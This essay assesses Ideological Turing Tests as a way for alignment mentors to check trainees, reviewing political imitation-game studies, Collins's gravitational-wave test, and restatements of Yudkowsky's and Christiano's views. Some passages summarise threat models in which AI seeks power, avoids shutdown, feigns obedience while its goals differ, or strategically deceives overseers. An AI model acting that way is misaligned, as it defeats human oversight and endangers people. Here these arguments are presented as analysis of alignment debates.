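Suppose a mentor uses Caplan's arrangement to test one trainee. The trainee answers questions alongside five people who hold the rival view. Six judges, who also hold that view, each name the person they think is the impostor. The trainee passes if at most one judge picks the trainee.

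Let p be the chance that any one judge picks the trainee. If the judges decide independently, the chance of passing is the chance that nobody picks the trainee plus the chance that exactly one judge does:

P(pass) = (1 − p)⁶ + 6p(1 − p)⁵

| Chance that each judge picks the trainee | Nobody does | Exactly one does | Trainee passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 (indistinguishable from a holder) | 0.335 | 0.402 | 74% |
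| 1/3 | 0.088 | 0.263 | 35% |
| 1/2 | 0.016 | 0.094 | 11% |

A trainee whom judges can't tell from a real holder of the view still fails about a quarter of the time by chance, while a trainee whom each judge spots half the time passes about one time in nine. A pass is decent evidence because it is nearly seven times as likely for the first trainee as for the second, but it would be unwise to give much weight to a single failure.

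The calculation also treats the judges as independent, which is too optimistic. Libresco's atheist judges shared a mistaken belief about a webcomic, and six researchers from one school probably share a few mistaken beliefs about outsiders. In the extreme case, all six always name the same person and provide no more information than one judge. The indistinguishable trainee then passes 83% of the time and the trainee they spot half the time passes 50% of the time, which makes the result nearly useless.

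### What breaks in a small field

Testing one trainee this way takes eleven holders, nearly a third of the roughly 35 people planned for the agent foundations conference at Carnegie Mellon. The mentor would need six fewer people if the five holders who wrote answers also read one another's and voted. Each knows that their own answer is real, so a random guess has a one-in-five chance of picking the trainee. With the same rule for passing, an indistinguishable trainee still passes 74% of the time, but one whom each holder spots half the time passes 19% of the time instead of 11%.

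Repeating the test would help, and researchers with more people to draw on do repeat it. Evans and colleagues ran imitation games on religion in several European countries, then repeated them about a year later to see whether they got the same results. But an alignment mentor who repeated the test would soon be asking the same few people to judge the same trainee.

Those people would also recognise each other's writing. When Collins passed a test by posing as a gravitational-wave physicist, the organisers had to edit out obvious signs of style. They also avoided personal questions, such as who had supervised the physicist's doctorate, and banned mathematical ones, though a test of agent foundations without mathematics would be strange. Hiding style is difficult for holders too. A Catholic who took part in one of Libresco's tests wrote on Patheos that it was hard to discuss important subjects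 without the usual examples and language. A mentor could ask a language model to rewrite every answer in the same style, but the model might also fill in a reason that the trainee had missed.

Some judges will already know what the trainee believes. Fox found that a speaker could still enjoy defending a position when the audience knew their views, but asking the audience to guess those views was pointless. In a field where people read each other's posts and meet at the same workshops, a trainee may have only one chance to take the test anonymously, early on, before they have learned enough to pass.

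People who hold a view may not agree on what it is. If real Christians can score 21% among Christians, a real shard theorist with unusual opinions could fail a test of shard theory. A commenter on Libresco's 2013 post pointed out that real holders and impostors would both do best by writing what a typical holder is supposed to think, with a few odd details added to sound like a real person. The test would then measure how well a trainee knows the stereotype. Libresco had told her participants to answer honestly as themselves, but the commenter replied that an honest person still has to choose which beliefs to mention.

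### The holder check as a substitute

A holder check avoids most of these problems because the trainee doesn't have to pass as a holder of the view. The mentor needs one willing holder, and it doesn't matter if that person knows the trainee well and recognises every sentence. The trainee can restate that person's own view, or a particular post by them, so the rest of the school doesn't have to agree with it. The holder can also explain what is wrong, which is probably more useful for training than the vote of a blind judge, who may just vote "fake" because of a turn of phrase.

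But a holder check doesn't provide a false-alarm rate. The holder might have objected just as much to a colleague's version, or approved almost any outsider's. The mentor can get a rough idea of this by also giving the holder a short statement by another holder, without saying who wrote which. Even so, one person's approval is weak evidence that other holders would accept the text.

The holder's approval also covers only what the trainee has written down. Collins and Evans suggest that people who can't take a full imitation game should ask themselves which questions they couldn't answer. A holder can find some of those questions by raising an objection to the view and asking the trainee to reply as a believer would.

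## What does passing prove?

Short political statements are easy to fake. In 2019, the psychologist Adam Mastroianni and his colleagues Jason Dana and Kris Nichols recruited 902 American Democrats and Republicans online. They randomly assigned each person to write at least 100 words beginning "I'm a Democrat because" or "I'm a Republican because", so about half the writers had to pass off the other party's beliefs as their own. Everyone could earn a bonus by convincing most readers.

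Another 746 Democrats and Republicans then read 16 statements each and guessed which were real, for up to $4. According to the report on Mastroianni's blog, Experimental History, they did about as well as chance (d′ was close to 0). They were no better at judging statements from their own party than from the other. They judged too many statements to be real, and they felt most confident when they judged one to be real, whether or not it was.

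Mastroianni and colleagues concluded that both parties pass the ITT and seem to understand each other "about as well as they understand themselves". This goes further than the data. If passing measured understanding, people who know the other party well should pass more often. But writers with many friends or relatives in the other party, or who lived in a state where it dominated, passed at most a few percentage points more often, and strong partisans did as well as weak ones. Writers also couldn't tell how well they had done. They predicted the success rate correctly on average, but their individual predictions were unrelated to their results.

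Mastroianni thinks everyone knows enough to pass because Americans hear about both parties all the time. It may also be that 100 words are too few for a deeper understanding to make any difference. A commenter under the post thought so, pointing out that anyone can write "I am a Republican" and that a paragraph isn't very different. Another commenter recognised a real statement without reading to the end, because it was long and rambling and contained a very specific local anecdote. Such details are useful for catching an impostor, but they have little to do with whether the impostor understands Republicans.

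The fakes did differ from the real statements. Nichols trained a lasso regression, a statistical model that keeps only the text features that help it predict, and it classified about 70% of the statements correctly. Adding BERT, a language model, improved the accuracy. The human readers had therefore missed something in the text, though it isn't clear whether the fakers had made mistakes about the other party or just phrased things differently. A mentor would want to correct mistakes but could ignore differences in phrasing.

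### Reasons that opponents accept

Brand and colleagues asked for separate reasons instead of a whole statement. They recruited 600 writers, 100 from each side of three British debates, over veganism, Brexit and Covid-19 vaccines. Each writer imagined chatting with someone from their own side and gave three reasons that person might offer, then did the same for the other side. A separate group of 1,200 people rated the reasons, with ten people from each side rating each one.

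Between 54% and 71% of the imitated reasons passed the relative criterion, which depends on ratings by people who really hold the imitated view. Results varied more on the absolute criterion, a rating of at least "agree". The last two columns of the table give these people's average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Writer's own side | Passed, relative criterion | Passed, absolute criterion | Rating of the imitations | Rating of real holders' reasons |
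|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | 71% | 32% | 4.46 | 4.49 |
| Non-vegan | 71% | 71% | 5.81 | 6.00 |
| For Covid-19 vaccines | 54% | 49% | 5.00 | 5.57 |
| Against Covid-19 vaccines | 54% | 54% | 5.21 | 5.96 |
| For leaving the EU | 64% | 46% | 4.88 | 5.12 |
| For remaining in the EU | 66% | 44% | 4.97 | 5.23 |

People who really held a position got higher ratings than their imitators in all six comparisons, but the gap was large only for vaccines. The pass rates are harder to interpret because the threshold is the real holders' average rating, so some of their own reasons would fail too. A pass rate of 71% could therefore be close to the best that anyone could do. Brand and colleagues leave open whether their figures show surprising success or surprising failure.

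The researchers had edited out third-person wording and sarcasm, so a writer who knew the other side's reasons but despised the people who gave them could also pass. That writer would probably fail quickly in a conversation.

Writers who passed thought better of their opponents. On veganism, 70% of those who passed the absolute criterion denied that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44% of those who failed. Under the relative criterion, the figures were 58% and 56%. The gap is probably larger under the absolute criterion because non-vegans passed it far more often than vegans did, and non-vegans probably also had less of a moral objection to the other side. On Brexit the difference was also small, with 41% of those who passed and 38% of those who failed denying that their opponents were ignorant. The exercise can't have caused any of these differences, because the writers rated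 their opponents before they wrote anything.

Brand and colleagues also predicted that people would pass more often if they frequently read about the topic or discussed it with people who disagreed, but they found no sign of this. On vaccines, people who discussed the subject more were, if anything, slightly less likely to pass. On veganism, more reading and more discussion were each associated with a lower chance of passing the absolute criterion. The researchers relied on people's own estimates of how often they did these things, and many may have read mostly their own side. A trainee can likewise read about alignment for a year and encounter rival schools only through their critics' summaries.

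In both experiments, people who had more contact with the other side did not imitate it better. Contact may bring less understanding than one would hope, or the tests may have been too easy for people who understood more to do better.

### Imitations that are too mild

Mike Yeomans got a less flattering result in *The straw man effect* (2022), where people showed a limited ability to simulate their opponents. He asked supporters and opponents of ObamaCare, the American health-care law, to describe the most common arguments on both sides, and rewarded them for doing it well. He used language-processing algorithms to compare the imitations with the genuine arguments, and found that the imitations were generally less extreme. Politically sophisticated people were better than others at describing their own side, but no better at describing the other side.

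On Experimental History, Mastroianni suggested that Yeomans might have got a different result because of the issue, or because he asked for a list of arguments rather than a whole statement. The list format can't be the whole explanation, since Brand and colleagues also asked for lists and their writers did fairly well. The scoring method probably matters more, since people who hold a view can easily agree with a toned-down version of it.

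Like Mastroianni's readers, who judged party statements, Yeomans's participants had trouble telling genuine arguments from imitations. In both studies, software could detect differences that people missed. The studies conflict on how partisan the imitations sounded, since Mastroianni's readers thought the fake statements sounded just as partisan as the real ones.

The same thing could easily happen in alignment. Suppose a trainee sums up agent foundations as the view that it would be good to understand agency better before building powerful AI. Almost everyone in agent foundations would agree, but so would many people outside it. This summary leaves out the school's controversial claim that experiments on present systems may not provide the understanding we need.

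### Changing position without passing

An ITT might be worth taking even if the result proves little, because arguing for a view may change how a person thinks about it. To test this, Gamba and colleagues randomly assigned 203 people from student pools at an American university to argue for their own position or the opposite one on issues such as abortion, affirmative action and mask rules.

In autumn 2023, 151 of the participants prepared a case and then debated it for 25 minutes in an anonymous chat. Both partners in each debate really held the same view, so one was always pretending. A year later, another 52 people wrote their case without debating anyone. Other participants judged who had the better argument and who was pretending, and people earned the main bonus only if they did well on both.

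The researchers measured how warmly people felt toward the other side and where they stood on the issue. The table shows the average change, in standard deviations with 95% confidence intervals, among people who argued against their own position. Positive numbers mean warmer feelings or movement toward the opposing view.

| | Straight after the session | Two to six weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings, after writing | 0.45 (0.10 to 0.81) | −0.15 (−0.60 to 0.30) |
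| Feelings, after debating | 0.26 (0.06 to 0.47) | 0.37 (0.12 to 0.61) |
| Position, after writing | 0.91 (0.61 to 1.21) | 0.73 (0.35 to 1.11) |
| Position, after debating | 0.61 (0.43 to 0.78) | 0.50 (0.30 to 0.71) |

(The paper's abstract gives the debaters' immediate change in position as 0.51, but the results section gives 0.61.)

People moved a long way toward the view they had argued for, and most of that movement was still there weeks later. The evidence on animosity is weaker. Writers' warmer feelings had disappeared by the follow-up. Debaters' feelings stayed warmer, but Gamba and colleagues could not show that people who argued for the opposing side warmed more than people who argued for their own. The benefit may have come partly from spending 25 minutes in a civil conversation.

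Writing the opposing case shifted people's positions 0.78 more than writing their own, both immediately and at the follow-up. Debating the opposing side shifted them 0.42 more than debating their own at first and 0.22 more at the follow-up, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Only 118 people answered the follow-up survey, and just 13 of them had written the opposing case, so the evidence for a lasting effect of writing comes from very few people. The debates and the writing sessions were also a year apart, which makes the two formats harder to compare.

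The judges' verdicts made no reliable difference to any of these outcomes. People whom the judges found authentic didn't warm to their opponents or change position more than the others did. Those who won on both argument and authenticity moved 0.28 less immediately after the session, though the interval only just excludes zero. The other intervals are wide enough to include a moderate effect. Gamba and colleagues think that preparing the case matters more than winning with it, which is a reasonable guess. A trainee who fails an ITT may therefore benefit as much from preparing as one who passes.

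Mentors have reason to be careful about treating the change in position as a benefit. The organisers assigned people to argue against whatever they already believed, so people on both sides moved toward each other's view, and they can't all have moved toward the truth. A trainee who spends a week making the case for shard theory and comes out more sympathetic to it may have learned something, but the sympathy is not evidence for shard theory.

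### The sociologist who passed as a physicist

Most people who take a political ITT have heard both sides for years. Harry Collins, the sociologist who argued with LIGO's director about detector noise, passed a test on a subject most people know nothing about. He describes it in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016). A gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions, and Collins and another physicist in the field each answered them. Nine more then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven couldn't tell which, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

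Collins could not do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help build the apparatus. He had learned the field by talking to physicists for nearly a decade, at conferences and over coffee and dinner. He calls what he acquired interactional expertise, which is fluency in a specialty's language without the ability to do its work. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work.

This fluency involves much more than knowing the vocabulary. Collins and Evans think someone who has it can understand a practice well enough to make technical judgements about it. They argue that peer reviewers and managers of technical projects depend on the same ability, since they often have to assess work they don't do themselves.

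By 2015 Collins was going to about one physics meeting a year and suspected that his expertise had faded. He took another test, with eight new questions. One was whether a single detector is enough to determine the position and distance of a continuous source. This time three gravitational-wave physicists also answered, as did three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department and two social scientists who knew Collins's work. Four other gravitational-wave physicists received the answers in random order and gave each one 1 to 4 points.

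The gravitational-wave physicists averaged 27 out of a possible 32, and Collins scored 25. The astronomers and astrophysicists averaged 19, and the social scientists 17. These low scores show that the markers could recognise a poor answer, just as ELIZA's low score showed that the judges could in the Turing test. The political experiments had no similar group that was likely to fail.

The result depended heavily on who marked the answers. Two social scientists with no special knowledge of the field gave all four groups between 17 and 20 points, and Collins got the 20. Even physicists struggled if they worked in a different field. Collins later asked a specialist in optics and a specialist in particle physics to mark the answers, and one of them gave nearly the same score to everyone.

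Collins also marked the answers, and in doing so found a mistake of his own. One question asked which kinds of noise a detector would avoid by being underground. He thought the main problem was wind changing the density of the air, which slightly changes the gravitational pull on the mirrors, and he was sure the physicists had got it wrong. His answer had been correct ten years earlier, but he had missed physicists' later conclusion that tiny ripples in the ground were the serious problem.

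Collins had also lost an ability that the questions didn't test. In 1996 Joe Weber, a pioneer of the field, published a paper claiming a link between gamma-ray bursts and gravitational waves. When Collins asked physicists what they thought of it, he found he was the only one who had read it. The paper looked respectable to an outsider, but Weber had so little credibility left that nobody else had bothered. In September 2015, when the first detection of gravitational waves set off many emails among the physicists, Collins had at least a rough idea of who 20 of the 45 senders were. He estimated that a few years earlier he would have known about 40. Without knowing the senders, he often couldn't tell how seriously to take them.

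### What a pass in alignment would be worth

A 100-word statement of a rival alignment view is probably closer to Mastroianni's test than to Collins's. Regular readers of the Alignment Forum have seen people argue that we get only one chance, or that progress will be smooth, and can write a convincing paragraph for either claim without knowing what follows from it.

Suppose a mentor thinks there is a 50% chance that a trainee understands the rival view. If 60% of trainees who understand it pass a short written test, and 50% of those who don't also pass, then a pass raises that probability to about 55%. If those pass rates are 75% and 10% on a harder test, a pass raises it to about 88%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a test is useful only if people who don't understand the view usually fail.

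Technical questions should make imitators fail more often, and the best evidence comes from the astronomers and astrophysicists. The one who did best had gone to seminars on gravitational waves, read papers for review committees and followed the popular articles. But the group's average answer was rated only a little better than "unconvincing". A prosaic alignment researcher who has followed agent foundations in the same way may also do worse than they expect.

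Still, Collins was one unusually well-prepared person, and he took part in designing and analysing his own test. His test also differed from the political ones in subject, judges and questions, so it's hard to say which of these made it demanding. Mastroianni suggests asking for 1,000 words or letting readers question the writers, but warns that people might struggle to write convincingly at that length even about their own beliefs, and that everyone may start to look suspicious under questioning. Nobody appears to have run these comparisons on alignment researchers.

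Passing even a demanding test wouldn't show that a trainee can do the rival school's research. Collins and Evans proposed the "strong interactional hypothesis" that, in principle, someone who has only talked with practitioners can become as fluent as they are, so that no test using language alone could tell them apart. They doubted this at first and looked for its limits by testing people who had been blind from a very early age, but to their surprise the limits didn't appear. They now think the hypothesis needs some modification for certain conditions present from birth, and they admit that it is hard to prove or disprove. But if it is even roughly right, a mentor can't determine just by asking harder questions whether a trainee can do research.

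Collins's own experience fits this. He once tried to work out some principles of gravitational-wave data analysis from what he knew, and ended up in a heated argument with the physicists. He and Evans later called the attempt futile and perhaps misguided. If a test leaves out mathematics, as his first imitation game did, a trainee might explain well why a definition of optimisation has to deal with a bottle cap, and answer objections, but still be unable to prove any theorems about that definition.

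Failing doesn't show a lack of research ability either, since the astronomers and astrophysicists who scored 19 had research fields of their own. A pass is more useful as evidence that a trainee can judge work they don't do, such as when reviewing another school's proposal or deciding whether to join that school. Collins thought his fluency was good enough for reasonable technical judgements of this kind. But a trainee would also need to know which researchers to take seriously, which a test of technical questions could easily miss.

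## What happened when researchers restated Yudkowsky's and Christiano's views?

Some alignment researchers have publicly restated a colleague's view and then received responses from that colleague or from people with similar views. The writers were established researchers, not trainees, and nobody ran a blind test. The restatements date from 2021 to 2024 and describe what people believed at the time.

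### Shah's draft summary

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, created the Alignment Newsletter, which summarises new research. In 2021 he summarised a debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, a more optimistic alignment researcher. On 6 November he sent them both the draft and asked them to check that he wasn't misrepresenting them. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) contains the emails.

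In Shah's draft, Yudkowsky's argument went roughly as follows. People will keep improving AI until they build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Then either AI destroys the world, or its makers use it for a "pivotal act" drastic enough to stop careless rivals from destroying the world. Both outcomes require plans with enormous effects. The simplest way to get such plans is "consequentialist" reasoning, which means forecasting what might happen, noticing obstacles and searching for ways around them. Developers select AI systems for impressive results, which favours this reasoning but doesn't determine what goals the plans serve. Most goals give a planner reason to seek power and avoid shutdown. Yudkowsky thought none of the proposed methods would prevent the resulting catastrophe.

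Ngo had replied that people might use a less dangerous AI to do better alignment research. They might also build an AI that only states plans and leaves people to carry them out, or one that aims for plans with certain properties, such as deference to its user.

Yudkowsky first objected to the words "main argument". He asked people not to describe anything that way unless he had done so himself, because he had tailored his answers to Ngo's questions and would have emphasised other things had Ngo asked different ones. Shah had naturally inferred that Yudkowsky relied most on what he argued at length. Shah accepted the correction and asked whether this was one of several independent arguments, so that refuting it would barely change Yudkowsky's mind, or whether Yudkowsky's pessimism depended on it. The published emails contain no answer, and Shah settled for "His argument in this dialogue".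 That wording is more accurate, but readers still can't tell whether the argument is a crux for Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky also objected to concepts that weren't his. Shah had written that we should expect catastrophe "unless we find a way to constrain the goals towards which plans are aimed". Yudkowsky replied that this was "not my ontology", meaning that he didn't divide up the problem in those terms, and that it ruled out a large part of the possible solutions. The second complaint matters more, because Shah's sentence implied that constraining an AI's goals was the only way to avoid catastrophe. Yudkowsky would say only that we should expect catastrophe by default.

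Shah then noticed that he had used the same concept a few lines earlier, where he wrote that selecting AI for impressive results "does not constrain the goals" of its plans. He asked whether to change that too, since something like it seemed crucial to the argument. The emails contain no answer to this either, and the sentence stayed in. So although Yudkowsky checked the summary carefully, it may still describe a crucial step in terms he wouldn't use.

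Yudkowsky also objected to how Shah used the word "agent". In Shah's restatement of his view, a misaligned plan is dangerous even if no "agent" specifically wanted its goal. Yudkowsky found this confused and said he would never put his opinion that way. If someone got stuck on the word, he would ask them to do without it. An outsider might expect a founder of alignment research to be comfortable with "agent" and add it to sound more authentic.

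Shah's most serious mistake concerned Ngo's suggestion about using AI for alignment research. Shah's draft said Yudkowsky found this plausible but unlikely, because an AI made of shallow rules of thumb would probably never do such research better than humans. Yudkowsky replied that it was "just not plausible", and argued instead that an AI able to do such powerful work would be dangerous because of what it could do, however it did it. He compared asking for a safely weak system that performs a world-saving task to asking for water that isn't wet.

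Shah did have a source for "plausible". In the debate, Yudkowsky had called the idea "among the more plausible advance-specified miracles we could get". Shah kept "plausible" but realised afterwards that Yudkowsky's point was that it would still be a miracle. Someone grading his draft as a summary against the transcript might well have accepted the word.

Ngo wasn't sure whether Yudkowsky was objecting that the argument was implausible or that Shah had summarised Ngo badly. Yudkowsky said he meant the argument and wouldn't presume to judge the summary on Ngo's behalf. Mentors who arrange a holder check may need to make the same distinction, because people asked only whether their own view was stated correctly can be tempted to rebut a rival's argument instead.

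Ngo also had corrections. He objected to the term "narrow AI" because he was talking about any system without world-destroying intelligence and agency, including some general ones that only answer questions. He pointed out that humans are general intelligences too and can't all destroy the world. Shah had also attributed to him the argument that narrow AI couldn't destroy the world because people wouldn't carry out plans to do so, which Ngo rejected because he thought plenty of people would.

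Robert Miles read the final version aloud on the Alignment Newsletter Podcast in *Alignment Newsletter #171* (January 2022). The table compares that version with the draft.

| Draft | Objection | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| "His main argument" | Yudkowsky had tailored his answers to Ngo's questions | "His argument in this dialogue" |
| Expect catastrophe unless people find a way to constrain the goals of AI plans | These weren't Yudkowsky's concepts, and they excluded other solutions | Expect catastrophe "by default" |
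| Using narrow AI for alignment research is plausible but unlikely to work | The work itself makes the AI dangerous | AI that helps enough to matter is almost certainly dangerous already |
| An AI that only states plans might be a small improvement | It isn't one if the plans are powerful enough to save the world | Shah removed the concession |
| Narrow AI might save the world | Ngo also meant some general AI | AI without "world-destroying intelligence and agency" might save it |
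| People wouldn't carry out a narrow AI's destructive plans | Ngo thought plenty of people would | Shah removed the claim |

Shah was an experienced summariser with a full transcript, but he changed the summary in at least eight places after hearing from the two debaters. He wasn't trying to pass for either of them, so these changes don't show how he would have done on an ITT. But in several places he got the reasons for a view wrong, and an ITT answer consists largely of reasons.

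### Finding the crux

Shah ended his draft by wishing the debate had focused more on whether narrow AI could do better alignment research, which seemed to him a major crux. In a chat later that day, Yudkowsky, who complained that optimists describe their plans too abstractly, asked Shah what this would look like in practice. Shah suggested an AI assistant that labels the parts of a neural network in terms humans understand, one that rewrites the network as readable code, and one that searches for inputs that make another AI misbehave.

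Yudkowsky had been worried about a much more powerful AI that could give people a complete theory of how to build a safe superintelligence. He had fewer objections to Shah's assistants but expected them to achieve too little. He thought better tools for reading networks might give people stronger evidence that an AI was planning to kill them, without giving them any way to fix it. Shah remarked that the crux had turned out to be something else. He still kept the sentence about a major crux in the newsletter, changing only "narrow AI" to "non-scary AI", so he may still have thought that some broader version of the claim was a major crux.

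Shah could test his guesses much faster in conversation than by email. He asked why Yudkowsky was so sure that an AI would carry its planning ability into new situations but lose its willingness to accept correction. Shah suggested that Yudkowsky might think abilities rarely carried over, and that planning was an exception because it was so useful. Yudkowsky said no and referred him to an earlier part of the debate. Shah learned in a minute that this guess was wrong, while two of the questions in his emails apparently never got an answer.

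Yudkowsky had the same kind of difficulty with Ngo, who kept asking for impressive predictions from Yudkowsky's theory of consequentialism. In a public discussion that Shah and Yudkowsky reprinted, Yudkowsky suggested that Ngo had grown up believing that every powerful theory must make such predictions, as Newton's theory of gravity did for Neptune. Ngo gave a different reason. He couldn't see into Yudkowsky's head, and successful predictions would help him tell a precise concept from an evocative metaphor. He asked Yudkowsky to assume that he was "at least making a more interesting error than that".

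In the same newsletter, Shah summarised another debate, between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, a leading figure in prosaic alignment. They disagreed about whether AI would improve smoothly or in sudden jumps. Shah thought they had mostly talked past each other, so he listed the ideas behind each view separately. The case for jumps was that a machine missing one of its 20 parts may do nothing until somebody adds it, and that a growing lump of fissile material stays inert until it explodes. The case for smooth progress was that a measure many people are working hard to improve tends to rise steadily, and that people usually build bad versions of a useful system before good ones.

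Shah then said he believed everything on both lists to some degree and wasn't sure either debater would strongly disagree with any of it. He concluded that they must disagree about something neither had made explicit. If so, a trainee could turn one of these lists into an ITT answer that the debater it describes would accept, and still not understand the dispute. A mentor could check for this by also showing the answer to someone on the other side. If that person accepts it too, the trainee has probably left out the crux.

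### Wentworth's delta with Yudkowsky

John Wentworth, who works on agent foundations, looked more directly for the underlying disagreement in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024). To explain what a delta is, Wentworth imagines two people's models of the world as computer programs that are identical except that one parameter is 5 in the first and 0.3 in the second. This one difference may change many of the programs' results, so two people can disagree about many things because of a single belief. Wentworth also describes a delta using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal models, where a "do" operation sets one variable by hand and lets everything that depends on it change. A delta is one or a few such operations that make one person's model roughly match another's.

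Wentworth published this post and a companion about Christiano in June 2024. In both, he said he wasn't attempting the other person's "Intellectual Turing Test", his name for the ITT, because he would keep using his own frames. He didn't discuss a weakness in the method. A delta has to reproduce another person's conclusions, but two different changes to a program can produce the same output, so Wentworth could arrive at all of Yudkowsky's conclusions through a belief that Yudkowsky doesn't hold.

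His best guess was that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, the world's structure favours certain concepts, so very different minds that learn about the same world will tend to arrive at many of the same ones. If it is true, people should be able to translate most human concepts faithfully into a powerful AI's concepts without the translation becoming impractically long.

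Wentworth then worked out what would follow if the hypothesis failed badly. Nobody could give an AI human values, because it would have no faithful equivalent of the things people value. It also couldn't reliably follow instructions as people meant them. An AI that wanted to keep "humans" around might replace us with something that took fewer resources and fitted its own idea of a human. Researchers who tried to read its internal states would find only rough correlations that broke down in new situations. Corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, would help only if the concept was natural enough for even an alien mind to share it. Wentworth thought a 99% chance of doom would be entirely reasonable in that world. He put the chance that Yudkowsky was basically right on this point at about 10–20%.

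Wentworth's evidence was a passage in Yudkowsky's 2022 list of dangers that described AI as "utterly alien on a staggering scale". But Yudkowsky sounded more moderate when he replied in the comments. He expected an AI to share some human concepts for predicting the natural world and wouldn't be surprised if it had distinct thoughts about electrons. He expected less overlap in concepts about possible actions, and the least in "reflective" concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, what counts as "easy to understand" depends on what takes a person effort, and an AI may have nothing like effort. Yudkowsky considered corrigibility and human values heavily reflective.

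So Wentworth was partly right about the concepts that matter most for alignment, but wrong to call the rejection general. Yudkowsky also doubted that machine learning could reliably aim an AI at any goal its builders chose, even if a good translation of the goal existed, and he guessed that more of the disagreement came from this doubt.

Wentworth replied that this probably wasn't a disagreement, because he didn't expect machine-learning training to aim an AI reliably either. He had no single alternative in mind, but one possibility was to find the part of a future AI that searches for plans and give it a new target. He said his disagreement with more optimistic people, such as Quintin Pope, one of the developers of shard theory, was over whether training could aim an AI. Yudkowsky had corrected Wentworth's account of Yudkowsky's views and misjudged Wentworth's own views in the same comment.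 Both people need to check a delta, since each holds only one of the two views.

Other readers also had reasons to doubt the proposed delta. In a comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, someone who had worked at Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), remembered Yudkowsky being more optimistic than they were about matching an AI's concepts to human ones. They recalled that he expected AI developers to solve much of this problem along the way, because a concept such as carbon atoms in a diamond stays useful as a mind learns more. The commenter didn't know whether Yudkowsky had since changed his mind. Another commenter compared the 2022 list with the 2024 reply and couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky had changed his view or was just writing more carefully in a conversation.

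### Taylor's version

When Jessica Taylor restated Yudkowsky's case in 2023, she also distinguished this from an ITT. She thought she would be pretty good at passing one for Yudkowsky on the difficulty of alignment, though not on when AGI will arrive. But in this piece she was looking for a view she found possible and that was close enough to his for people to talk in the same language.

Taylor assumed that the human brain contains one or more systems that roughly maximise expected utility, meaning that they choose whatever should turn out best on average by their own standards. She also assumed that these systems' goals depend heavily on human evolution, so an AI wouldn't develop the same goals by default. From there she argued, much as Yudkowsky does, that an AI good at solving hard problems will tend to plan around the consequences of its actions. An AI with long-term goals may also obey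 people for a while because doing so is useful, so its obedience is weak evidence about its goals.

She disagreed with Yudkowsky openly. She didn't accept his claim about the fragility of human values as he stated it, and she replaced boredom, his example of a basic value, with avoiding pain. She also wasn't very worried that the machine learning of the time would produce a powerful AI with dangerous long-term goals. One commenter couldn't see how anyone would get from her argument to Yudkowsky's level of pessimism.

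Wentworth reached Yudkowsky's conclusion through reasoning that Yudkowsky only partly accepted, while Taylor kept more of the reasoning but stopped short of the conclusion. A mentor can check for Taylor's problem by asking whether the trainee's version leads to what the rival school recommends, but checking for Wentworth's requires someone who holds the view.

### Wentworth's delta with Christiano

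In the companion post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) guessed that Christiano thinks it is generally easy to verify whether a solution to a problem is any good. Wentworth disagrees, using the things in his house as an example. If he picked one at random, such as a keyboard or a pair of flip-flops, and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find it was worse than it should be in ways he hadn't noticed. Buyers overlook such flaws, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them.

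Wentworth argued that if verification were generally easy, people could safely delegate almost anything to AI, including alignment research. They could even delegate it repeatedly, as in Christiano's model HCH, in which a person splits a question among several AIs, which split their parts among others until each piece is small enough to answer immediately. Large organisations would mostly work well. Software would contain few hidden flaws for AI to fix, so AI would improve smoothly instead of suddenly finding huge gains. Wentworth thought the question of how easy verification is accounted for most of his known disagreements with Christiano. He gave "approximately-zero probability" to Christiano being basically right about verification, but thought there was a real chance that people would successfully delegate most alignment work to AI.

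People closer to Christiano's views disputed the description. A commenter whom others in the thread called Mark said it wasn't accurate at all. He said Christiano doesn't think that verification is generally easy or that delegation always works, and that Christiano hires people well because he knows how hard it is to tell whether someone is good at their job. But Mark preferred to answer questions about his own views, so he gave little detail about what Christiano does believe.

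Rohin Shah explained in the same thread that he and Christiano accept that verification is easier than generation, meaning that checking something takes less work than producing it. Suppose that designing a good refrigerator takes a year and finding its flaws takes a month. Verification is then much easier than generation, but it still isn't easy. Hidden flaws in refrigerators therefore don't count against Shah's claim unless designing a better refrigerator from scratch would be easier than noticing them.

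Shah also had other reasons for the conclusions Wentworth had derived. He based his view that large organisations often do better than small ones on examples, and he didn't consider organisations a good guide to groups of AIs anyway. On delegating alignment research, he asked readers to imagine that people have AIs twice as smart as themselves and must align others four times as smart. If they have failed to align the first AIs, more research by humans alone probably won't change much. If they have succeeded, they will surely do better with those AIs' help. This argument requires AI to improve without enormous jumps, but Shah said it hardly depends on how easy verification is.

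The weakness in the method caused a problem here, because Wentworth had found one belief that would produce several of Christiano's conclusions, but Shah could reach them without it. Shah conceded that he and Christiano might be fooling themselves, and that their intuitions might come from the stronger claim without their realizing it. That is a fair reason not to treat people as infallible about their own views, since they can know what they would say without knowing which of their beliefs lead them to say it. Still, to show that they relied on the stronger claim, Wentworth would have had to explain why Shah's other arguments weren't enough.

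Another commenter thought Wentworth had misunderstood HCH, which they saw as an abstract definition for thought experiments rather than a plan for an actual bureaucracy of AIs. A critic also complained that the HCH model was eight years old, and asked why Wentworth hadn't discussed more recent work from the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded.

### The argument about verification

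Several readers argued with Wentworth about verification. One pointed out that they could easily tell whether a water bottle was watertight or a pepper grinder worked without knowing how to make either. Another said you can find out whether a chair is comfortable by sitting on it. Wentworth replied that his neck had often become sore at a desk because he had been holding it at an awkward angle without noticing. He argued that some important properties are easy to check and people can safely outsource those, but that people usually also care about properties that aren't easy to check.

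He thought a single property could stop people from handing over alignment to AI if it was necessary for their survival and hard to check. His candidates included whether an AI is strategically deceiving people, whether it is building another AI, and whether its idea of a "human" extends to new cases as ours does.

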